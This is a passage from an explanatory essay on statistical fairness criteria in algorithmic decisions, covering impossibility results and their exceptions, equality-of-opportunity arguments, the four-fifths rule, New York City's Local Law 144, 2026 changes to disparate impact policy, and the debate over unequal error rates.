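A perfect score can satisfy separation and sufficiency together, even if its values are not zeros and ones. Nielsen and Stewart describe two groups in which everyone with Y = 1 scores 4/5 and everyone else scores 3/4. The base rates are 2/3 and 1/2, yet both criteria hold. They present this as a non-trivial exception, though they later write that no such exceptions exist. The two statements are compatible if "perfect score" includes any score that becomes perfect after relabelling, in this case by changing 4/5 to 1 and 3/4 to 0.

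A more useful exception arises when sufficiency applies to the score and separation to the decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover this combination. An invented example with 110 applicants in each group shows that both criteria can hold in this case.

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 60 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Group b | 10 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

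Assume the score is calibrated in both groups, so that 80% of people who score 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score. Group a then contains 66 repayers and group b contains 44. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 accepts 48 of the 66 repayers in group a and 32 of the 44 in group b, or 73% of each. It also accepts 12 of the 44 defaulters in group a and 18 of the 66 in group b, or 27% of each. The score satisfies sufficiency and the decision satisfies separation, even though the base rate is 60% in group a and 40% in group b.

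The decision itself necessarily violates sufficiency. Of the accepted applicants, 80% repay in group a and 64% in group b. The score also violates separation. At a cutoff of 0.7, the lender accepts 73% of repayers in group a but only 18% in group b. Few real scores would give the groups equal error rates at a single cutoff, so a court with a calibrated risk score could usually equalize error rates only by treating some defendants with the same score differently.

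Independence and separation can hold together when the outcome has three values. Suppose a borrower can default (Y = 0), repay late (Y = 1) or repay on time (Y = 2).

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Share of group a | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Share of group b | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

Separation holds because people with the same outcome have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Independence holds because both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. The decision is also informative, because it accepts everyone who repays on time and nobody who defaults. Compared with group b, group a's share of defaulters is 20 percentage points higher, its share of late payers is 40 points lower, and its share of people who pay on time is 20 points higher. Weighted by the chance of acceptance for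 each outcome, these differences cancel: 0 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 0. With only two outcomes, a group with more repayers has equally fewer defaulters, so the differences can cancel only if the lender accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

Sufficiency still fails, since 80% of the accepted applicants in group a pay on time and only 40% of those in group b do. The exception also disappears if the auditor records only whether people repay. The lender accepts 83% of repayers in group a and 62.5% in group b, because more of the repayers in group b pay late. Grazioso and colleagues give the general condition for this kind of cancellation and consider it exceedingly rare unless someone arranges it.

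Relaxed criteria are easier to satisfy together. *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* examines seven common metrics for yes-or-no decisions and finds twelve combinations to which no further metric can be added, seven with two metrics and five with three. Equal opportunity and predictive parity, for example, can hold together. If the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group accepted only 40 defaulters from group b, the true positive rate would be 80% and the positive predictive value 85.7% in both groups. The groups would still differ in their false positive rates and negative predictive values, which these two metrics do not compare.

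### Matched groups and weaker criteria

Since the conflict depends on unequal base rates, one response is to compare groups with equal base rates. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes applying the criteria to matched groups. In matching, a method from causal research, the auditor pairs each member of one group with a member of the other who has similar relevant characteristics, and leaves out people without a counterpart.

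Suppose 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants repay in both groups. Group a has 400 high-income and 200 low-income applicants, while group b has 100 and 500. The lender accepts all high-income applicants and no others. An auditor who matches on income can pair 100 high-income and 200 low-income applicants from each group with applicants from the other.

| | Group a, everyone | Group b, everyone | Group a, matched | Group b, matched |
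|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 89% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Among all applicants, the lender satisfies sufficiency but violates separation. Among applicants matched on income, it satisfies sufficiency, separation and independence. An auditor can use the matched comparison to check whether the lender treats people with the same income alike. But the matched figures don't show that, among all applicants, repayers in group b are half as likely to get a loan as repayers in group a. Like conditional statistical parity, matching on income can also hide discrimination that lowered incomes in group b or led the lender to choose income as its criterion.

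Matching also reconciles the criteria only if it makes the base rates equal. If matched applicants from the two groups still repay at different rates, the proofs still apply to them. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, examines this question by analysing the COMPAS data before and after matching.

Nielsen and Stewart keep the original groups and equal error rates, but look for a weaker substitute for calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva had already proposed one, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. The conflict remains, because if both averages exceed their base rates by the same amount, the excess cancels when we subtract one group's equation from the other's, and the score must again be perfect.

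Nielsen and Stewart's own proposal, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 0.25, the predictor overestimates the risk of the group as a whole, and Spanning fails. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning. Nielsen and Stewart also see it as an advantage that only a perfect score can satisfy Spanning for every possible grouping. By contrast, a score could satisfy sufficiency for every grouping by giving each person a different, arbitrary number, since no two people would then share a score.

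Spanning and equal error rates can hold together when base rates differ. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two of the three people in one group and two of the four in the other have Y = 1. The predictor gives a score of 1 to one of those two people in each group and 0 to everyone else. In both groups, the true positive rate is 50%, the false positive rate is 0%, and the base rate lies between 0 and 1.

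The loan example also shows that Spanning is a weak requirement, since any yes-or-no decision satisfies it if the lender accepts and rejects at least one person in each group. The lender therefore satisfies both of Nielsen and Stewart's requirements, although 86% of its borrowers in group a repay and only 63% of those in group b do. Their examples with intermediate scores are also less impressive than they look, because in each of them everyone with Y = 1 scores higher than everyone with Y = 0, so relabelling the score's values would make it perfect.

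Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and don't claim that it is enough for fairness. They combine it with equal error rates, and this is their reply to the charge that it is easy to manipulate. A developer who gave out a few scores of 0 and 1 merely to satisfy Spanning might make the error rates unequal, and couldn't be sure of avoiding this without knowing people's outcomes. But decisions that already have equal error rates satisfy Spanning almost automatically. The proposal preserves a safeguard against grossly biased scores, but not the assurance that a score or decision means the same in each group, which was Northpointe's defence of COMPAS.

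### What the conflict says about fairness

Barocas and colleagues believe the impossibility results reveal moral dilemmas rather than an artifact of statistical decision making. A bank that relies on accurate predictions from people's present circumstances won't lend equally to groups whose qualifications differ on average. To make its errors fall equally on the groups, it may have to treat seemingly similar applicants differently. In their view, such approaches differ on who should bear the burden of fairness and how far a decision maker is responsible for measurement errors.

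Conflicting criteria create a dilemma only if they express things that decision makers owe to people. According to the same chapter, none of the criteria has a strong moral foundation, so a conflict between the formulas need not be a conflict between duties. Even so, a lender with imperfect information may have to choose which criterion to give up, and that choice affects who loses out. It may be unable to give repayers the same chance of a loan in both groups, and do the same for defaulters, while also ensuring that the borrowers it accepts from each group are equally reliable.

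In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden uses an imagined case of coin flips to argue that calibration within groups is the only prominent statistical criterion that fairness requires. If he is right, ProPublica's figures don't show that COMPAS was unfair, and there is no dilemma, because fairness requires only one of the conflicting criteria. Nielsen and Stewart suspect that the coin case differs in kind from real predictions, because Hedden's predictor knows each person's objective chance of the outcome, which nobody knows about a defendant.

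Hedden's conclusion depends on that case and doesn't follow from the impossibility results alone. They show that a decision maker can't always satisfy every criterion, but not which one to drop. Two genuine duties can conflict, as when someone has made two promises and can keep only one. So the incompatibility of separation and sufficiency is no evidence that either is spurious.

Green and Hu, quoted in *Algorithmic Fairness*, write that calling these results an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The proofs support this objection in part, because each takes the base rates and the use of predictions as given, and institutions can change both. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a court worried about missed hearings could provide transport and child care, instead of predicting who will fail to appear and punishing them for it. Such help might reduce missed hearings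 in every group, and the court would then have less need to decide whose errors matter most.

If rearrest rates differ between groups and COMPAS labels are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the labels will violate separation or sufficiency. A court that keeps using them will have to justify that violation to the people it affects.

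## Judging independence: equal shares and equality of opportunity

Independence requires a lender, college or employer to accept the same share of applicants from every group. People who think justice demands this usually appeal to equality of opportunity. That ideal has several versions, which differ on what a decision maker owes applicants whose chances in life were unequal before they applied.

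### Three views of equality of opportunity

Suppose two students of equal ability and ambition apply to a college. One went to a well-funded school and has an average grade of 90. The other went to a poor school and has an average of 80. On the narrow view, as *Relative notions of fairness* describes it, the college should treat applicants alike if they are similarly qualified now, so it may prefer the student with 90. On the middle view, it should discount differences that past injustice or misfortune caused, and treat the two as equals. The broad view requires society to give people of equal ability and ambition the same prospects. Applied to the schools, this would have prevented the gap in grades.

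| View | Who has to act | Who bears the cost | Rough statistical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Decision makers | Nobody | Individual fairness |
| Middle | Decision makers, especially at turning points in people's lives | Decision makers, who may pass it on to applicants | Several, including separation |
| Broad | The government, continuously | Taxpayers | Independence |

Nobody has to give anything up under the narrow view, because more relevant criteria and better data also help decision makers reach their own goals. A college that adopts the middle view may have to pay for summer classes, and if its places are limited, the applicants it turns away also bear some of the burden. Taken to its conclusion, the middle view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it, because that person could have repaid it in a more just world. The middle view is more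 persuasive for insurance, where many people want insurers to ignore the cost of an illness that the customer couldn't avoid.

The broad view comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) quotes a passage in which he calls native endowments "merely potential". Which talents people develop depends on encouragement, institutions and luck, so differences in their present skills partly reflect differences in their circumstances. Rawls still accepts some inequalities that reflect different endowments and motivation, but he requires that social class at birth play no role in them and that institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects possible.

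The economist John Roemer says the disagreement is about "when the competition starts". Before that point, people aren't responsible for how they compare with others. A college might decide that the competition has barely begun at 18, while an employer filling a senior post might treat the applicants' careers as a fair contest.

Roemer also proposed correcting for unequal starts by sorting people into types according to their circumstances and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their type. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, illustrate this with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Their version of Rawls's principle gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have equal education.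 Roemer's gives the same prospects to Alice and Ben, who rank first among the women and the men respectively, and Bob's prospects may be worse than Alice's.

Roemer's approach leads to independence, because if a college admits the top 20% of every type, then every type has an admission rate of 20%. A Texas law similarly guarantees a place at a state-funded university to students who graduate in the top 10% of their high school class. Here, a student's type is their high school. The same share of students qualifies at every school, but the shares of Black and White students who qualify may still differ.

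*Relative notions of fairness* pairs independence with the broad view because both aim at a proportional distribution of resources, but it calls the relationship tenuous. The middle view seems to match independence at least as well. A college that must admit an equal share of each group's applicants has to bear the burden of making up for earlier disadvantage, and do so in a single decision, whereas the remedy under the broad view is to improve the schools and leave the admissions policy alone.

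### Merit, desert and equal claims

All three views hold that people of similar merit should have similar chances. They disagree about whether to count the merit people have now, the merit they would have had in fairer circumstances, or their potential. Merit depends on what is useful to the institution, while desert depends on what the applicant has done. An employer might expect equally good work from a student who worked hard at school and one who skipped classes. The two then have equal merit, but the first may deserve the job more.

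There are also two kinds of reason for rewarding merit: people with the right abilities are entitled to the opportunity, and everyone benefits when capable people do important work. The second can also support helping a disadvantaged group, since society loses the contributions of members who never realize their potential.

Independence takes no account of individual merit or desert, because the formula doesn't distinguish between the people in a group. Heidari and colleagues prove that independence is equivalent to their version of Rawls's principle if everyone is equally deserving. This assumption is plausible for places in a lifeboat but much less so for loans, where it implies that people who would default deserve a loan as much as people who would repay.

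### The argument from equal ability

A better defence of independence allows that individuals differ in ability and ambition. According to *Relative notions of fairness*, one can argue that these differences cancel out at the level of groups. If two groups begin with the same potential but one ends up less qualified, its circumstances must have held it back. For groups that society has long mistreated, the likely cause is injustice. An institution that accepts a smaller share of their members passes that injustice on. It can avoid this by accepting the same share of each group.

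This argument relies on several assumptions, including that groups have equal potential. Averaging over many people cancels out random differences between individuals, but not systematic differences between groups. Nobody can check the assumption of equal potential directly, because people only develop abilities in particular circumstances. For race and gender it is a reasonable presumption, because much of the observed difference has known social causes. The argument also relies on separating ambition from circumstances, which is difficult because people who expect rejection may stop trying.

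Equal averages are also not enough. Suppose test scores in two groups are normally distributed with an average of 100, but the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 12 in the other. A college that accepts only scores above 120 will take 2.3% of the first group and 4.8% of the second. The argument therefore holds only if potential has the same distribution among applicants from both groups. If only the most able members of one group apply, the applicants from the two groups will differ even if the populations don't.

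The next assumption is that differences in qualifications result from injustice. Hertweck and colleagues say differences can arise from "life's bias", which affects how far people turn their potential into ability, or from "measurement bias", which affects how accurately a decision maker sees that ability. They use an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which women have worse credit records than men. If lenders have been more lenient with men who paid late, the records misstate how reliable women are. If women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay, the records are accurate but reflect an unequal society.

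Not every such influence is unjust. Some philosophers think parents do nothing wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Giving extra medical care to a population with a high rate of a genetic disease treats groups differently, but reduces an undeserved inequality. Theories of justice differ on other cases. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people aren't responsible, including inequality due to natural talent, which Rawls accepts under his conditions. So an auditor who finds unequal acceptance rates has a reason to look for unequal opportunity, but needs both the facts and a theory of justice to decide whether it exists.

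Finally, the argument holds only if accepting equal shares is the right response to injustice. In a counterexample from Hertweck and colleagues, members of a "green" and an "orange" group have the same innate risk of a severe congenital disorder. Discrimination has forced many green families to live near chemical factories, where pollution makes the disorder more common. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which children need it.

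Suppose that 40 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of 1,000 orange pregnancies require the therapy. The doctors treat exactly those 50, which violates independence. If they instead treated 25 in each group, 15 green children would have the disorder and 15 orange children would suffer migraines without any benefit. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has a claim against the accurate decisions, since each patient already receives the better option. The unequal treatment rates reveal an injustice, but the remedy is to reduce the pollution or help families move.

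The counterexample refutes the general rule that unjust differences call for independence. It is less relevant to jobs and loans, where a rejected applicant would usually prefer a different decision. Hertweck and colleagues reply that acceptance can also be harmful, for example when a university is too demanding for a student. This is true for some applicants, but a rejected applicant often has a complaint that nobody in the medical case has.

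Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample supports independence where there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones wherever they are likely to save the most people. The orange group mostly lives in the dense city and the green group in the suburbs, so orange residents are ten times as likely to survive. Nobody forced either group to live where it does. They still think equal chances of rescue would be fairer, because everyone has the same need and nobody should lose their life for living in a suburb. They would balance this against the number of lives saved, and they admit that the example is less decisive than the medical one.

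The two cases differ in whether the predicted outcome affects what people are owed. In the medical case, the outcome is the disorder, which is why someone needs the therapy. In the flood case, the outcome is whether a drone's trip will succeed, which doesn't affect how much a person needs rescuing. Independence is easiest to defend when the predicted outcome gives nobody a stronger claim. Lending is a harder case because a person's ability to repay is relevant to the decision but may reflect injustice.

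### Objections to equal shares

When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates independence. A lender with perfect foresight could therefore accept equal shares of each group only by turning away people who would repay or lending to people who would default. Defenders of independence can reply that injustice produced the lower repayment rate in group b. This is a good reason to help group b, but a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off. A grant or a subsidized interest rate could help without that risk, and would spread the cost among taxpayers, as the broad view recommends.

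*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) presents conditional statistical parity, which compares only people with the same qualifications, as an answer to the complaint that independence ignores merit. But an institution that adopts it returns to the narrow view, because it no longer has to discount any difference in those qualifications, whatever caused it.

An institution can also equalize shares without helping anyone. The lender accepts 56% of group a and 38% of group b. If it cuts group a's rate to 38%, independence holds, but 180 people in group a lose their loans and group b gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down. Heidari and colleagues note that some egalitarians therefore prefer to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, and allow inequalities that help achieve this.

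Independence can also hold when a company selects applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from another, as Barocas and colleagues point out. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 30 of them suitable, and the company hires 20 from each. It interviews applicants from group a thoroughly and hires 18 suitable people. It chooses at random from group b and hires 6 suitable people on average. The acceptance rates are equal, but 90% of the new employees from group a can do the job, compared with an average of 30% from group b. Managers may later conclude from this record that people from group b are worse workers.

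The company need not intend this. It may have more experience with group a, or more data from that group to train a model on. In a related pattern called the "glass cliff", firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives when the firm is already struggling, and often replace them with White men when it does badly.

A defender of independence can answer that it was never meant to be the only test. In the hiring example, the base rates are equal, so the company could also satisfy separation and sufficiency, and testing either would expose the carelessness. When base rates differ, the criteria conflict, so adding a second one is no longer a simple solution.

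Equal shares of a decision may not bring equal benefits. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of targeted advertisements, which may tell wealthy people about useful products while tempting poor people to take payday loans (small, short-term loans at very high interest). An advertiser that reaches 10% of each group satisfies independence but may help one group and harm the other. Police patrols can likewise protect one neighbourhood and burden another. In such cases, an auditor should compare how the decisions affect people, which requires information beyond the acceptance rates. Equal shares today also don't guarantee equal wealth later, because that depends on the decisions' effects.

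### The four-fifths rule

American employment law treats unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended this prohibition to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than White workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. This kind of liability is called disparate impact, and it doesn't require proof of intent.

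In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These contain the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. Suppose an employer hires 48 of 120 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and their ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the employer had hired 26 women, the ratio would have been 0.81, which is above it.

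The ratio has technical weaknesses. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 10 percentage points runs from about −3 to 23, so chance could explain the difference. The result also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The employer rejects 60% of the men and 70% of the women, and 60/70 is 0.86, above four fifths.

A low ratio isn't enough to decide a legal case. Under a 1991 statute, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test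 for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

The four-fifths rule is therefore a poor definition of justice. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may have chosen everyone with a test that the job requires, while an employer with a ratio of 1 may have hired carelessly from one group. The number 0.8 also has no moral basis, since nobody thinks that, if an employer hires 40% of men, hiring 32% of women is just but hiring 31% is unjust. Investigators only need a threshold for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and a rough one can serve that purpose.

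Hertweck and colleagues cite research showing that vendors of hiring algorithms nevertheless treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint. They also note that a demonstration of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for auditing models, described statistical parity as satisfied whenever the rule was met. Adjusting scores until the ratio reaches 0.8 removes the warning sign but doesn't show that the scores measure anything relevant to the job.

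### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish such ratios. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40%, 34% and 28% of three groups, the ratios are 1, 0.85 and 0.70. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while publishing a ratio of 0.5. The audit also does not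 have to test whether the tool predicts job performance.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The published ratios may therefore come mainly from employers with favourable results, and may not represent hiring tools in general. The city has promised improvements.

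### Disparate impact policy in 2026

The federal government is abandoning disparate impact as an enforcement tool. Executive Order 14281, which Seyfarth Shaw quotes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), aims to eliminate this form of liability "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. In its view, a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

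The opinion argues that employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to improve their numbers. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The case shows that an institution trying to correct a disparity at the point of decision can harm candidates who have earned a promotion.

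The vendors' use of the four-fifths rule suggests the concern about incentives is justified. But the opinion's remedy does much more than prevent quotas. It presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, although *Griggs* rejected requirements of these kinds. It would also leave little room for the idea behind the middle view, that an employer can perpetuate an injustice without intending to. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has applied the law's rules on intent and on effects side by side for decades, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

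The Education Department also rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). That same month, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file the EEO-1 and related reports, which record the race and sex of their workers. Without these records, outsiders would find it harder to detect disparities.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It also reports that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the proposal as under White House review.

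Neither the opinion nor the withdrawal of the guidelines repeals the 1991 statute. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the agency that used to bring such cases.

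## Judging separation: who bears the errors

Barocas and colleagues admit in *Relative notions of fairness* that separation, or error rate parity, is the hardest of the three criteria to connect to a moral principle. Many people nonetheless think that the unequal error rates ProPublica found in COMPAS are plainly unfair.

### Errors as a burden on a group

In defending separation, Barocas and colleagues treat the two kinds of error differently. When a court detains someone who would not have reoffended, that person loses their freedom for nothing. Releasing someone who then reoffends makes the public less safe, but this harm depends mostly on how many such people the court releases, not on their group. Barocas and colleagues therefore care mainly about wrongful denials of freedom or opportunity. This supports only one of separation's two conditions, which is equal false positive rates in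 criminal justice (where Y = 1 means reoffending) and equal true positive rates in lending (where Y = 1 means repayment).

The rate of wrongful denials can serve as a rough measure of the burden a system places on a group. Detention also hurts families and neighbours, so a group with many wrongful detentions may fall further behind. This connects separation with the middle view of equality of opportunity, under which decision makers should not perpetuate past injustice. But error rates can't show whether a court has this effect, and Barocas and colleagues note that a gap in error rates between groups doesn't by itself require any particular remedy.

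A gap in error rates can still affect who should pay for better predictions. Society usually lets a lender decide how much to spend on data, because borrowers would bear some of the cost. But if the errors fall mainly on one group, the lender is saving money by leaving that group with worse predictions, and it is reasonable to ask the lender to spend more.

Sometimes more data won't close the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose most defaults follow layoffs that nobody can foresee, and one group has less secure jobs. Even with the best possible model, the lender may turn away a larger share of the people in that group who would have repaid. The lender could use a more lenient cutoff for the group, but it would then treat people with the same score differently, and it might go out of business. Barocas and colleagues conclude that large gaps that nobody can close are a reason to question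 the use of prediction itself.

### How accurate predictions produce unequal errors

Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact chance of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. The defendants belong to two groups of 1,000 each.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Defendants with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Would reoffend | 400 | 280 |
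| Detained, among those who would not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Released, among those who would reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

Like the lender whose credit score gave each person's true chance of repaying, the court treats people with the same risk alike but violates separation. Its false positive rate is three times as high in group a. Group a has more people with a 60% risk, 40% of whom would not reoffend, which makes the rate's numerator larger. It also has fewer people overall who would not reoffend, which makes the denominator smaller.

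This can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose a third group has 1,000 people, each with a 40% risk. Its base rate is the same as group a's, but the court detains none of them, so its false positive rate is 0%. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on its average.

Error rates can differ between groups even when the court applies the same standard to both, because they also count people far from the cutoff. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Comparing people at the margin, meaning those close to the cutoff, would show whether the standard is the same.

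Predictive values have the same weakness. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied tests that compare how often decisions succeed in each group, such as how often borrowers repay. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that differences in risk distributions can make such tests misleading. They propose a test that estimates the cutoffs and the risk distributions together. Infra-marginality is therefore not a reason to replace error rates with the predictive values of decisions.

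### The case for a single cutoff

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that decision makers should usually estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. Let c be the cost of detaining someone and b the benefit of preventing a crime. Detaining a person with risk r has an expected benefit of r × b, so it is worthwhile only if r > c / b. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff is 25%. When costs and benefits are the same for everyone, using a different cutoff for one group means detaining some people who should go free or releasing some who should be detained.

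The court in the example could satisfy separation by releasing a randomly chosen third of the high-risk people in group a and detaining 100 randomly chosen low-risk people in group b. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 22%, and the court would release half of the reoffenders in each.

| | One cutoff | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detained, group a | 200 | 133 |
| Wrongly detained, group b | 80 | 160 |
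| Wrongly detained, total | 280 | 293 |
| Reoffenders released, total | 260 | 340 |

Group a suffers fewer wrongful detentions, but group b suffers twice as many, and the court makes more errors of both kinds.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find a similar conflict in the Broward County data, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. If the best rule is to detain defendants whose risk is above 25%, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates is to raise the cutoff to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for White defendants. (The paper swaps these two numbers but describes the consequences correctly.) The court would then detain White defendants whose risk is too low to justify it and release Black defendants with a risk of up to 31%, whose own communities would suffer most of the resulting crime.

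Corbett-Davies and Goel also doubt that false positive rates measure a group's burden. Suppose prosecutors start charging members of group a with minor drug offences, which brings 500 more people before the court, each with a 20% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all, and 400 would not reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 200 in 600 (33%) to 200 in 1,000 (20%), although the group is worse off. This example is a serious problem for Barocas and colleagues' defence. Wrongful detentions per resident would be a better measure, but equalizing them across groups is a different criterion from separation.

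Some researchers hope that requiring equal false positive rates would encourage developers to collect better information about the group with the higher rate. But in Broward County, the predictions were already about equally good for both groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants. A developer could also meet the requirement by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants with their average. When false positive rates became equal, the area had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. An auditor who tests both halves of separation is more likely to notice this, because such a score also misses more reoffenders.

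A longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, a hospital should test everyone whose risk of diabetes is above 2%. The patient bears the cost and receives the benefit, so moving a group's cutoff to equalize error rates would harm members of that group.

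The argument is less convincing for detention, where the defendant is harmed and other people benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the benefits mostly stay within the defendant's community. But those benefits do little for a defendant whom the court detains needlessly. They also accept that different cutoffs may be right if detention does more harm to Black defendants than to White defendants.

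Both sides have reason to want more accurate predictions. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a certain margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to applying a single standard, and that this also holds within each group. The two sides disagree about what to conclude from any gap that remains when predictions are as accurate as possible.

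### Do unequal errors give anyone a complaint?

The philosopher Robert Long argues that a gap in false positive rates is not unfair in itself. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), he imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In this example, a false positive is a B given to a paper that deserves an A. In both sections, 80% of the Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
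|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers that receive a B | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, gets a B for a paper that deserves an A. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in Section 1. Long replies that the teacher grades both sections the same way, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. If a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain about it, and it isn't unfair.

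The example is weaker than it looks. Of the 20 As in Section 1, 18 are correct, but only 6 of the 10 As in Section 2 are, so an A is less reliable in Section 2. For Long's numbers to hold, papers that deserve an A must be harder to recognize in Section 2. They may be closer to the borderline, in which case his reply works. But the teacher may instead be bad at judging a style of writing common in Section 2. Filbert could then reasonably complain that the teacher is worse at recognizing good work by students like him, even though his paper would get the same grade in Section 1.

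Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, change the example so that the groups are Buddhist and Muslim students, and two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs given to each group are correct. Only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who deserve an A receive one, compared with 200 of the 201 deserving Muslim students. It is hard to believe that the 100 Buddhist students who deserve an A but receive a B have no complaint as a group.

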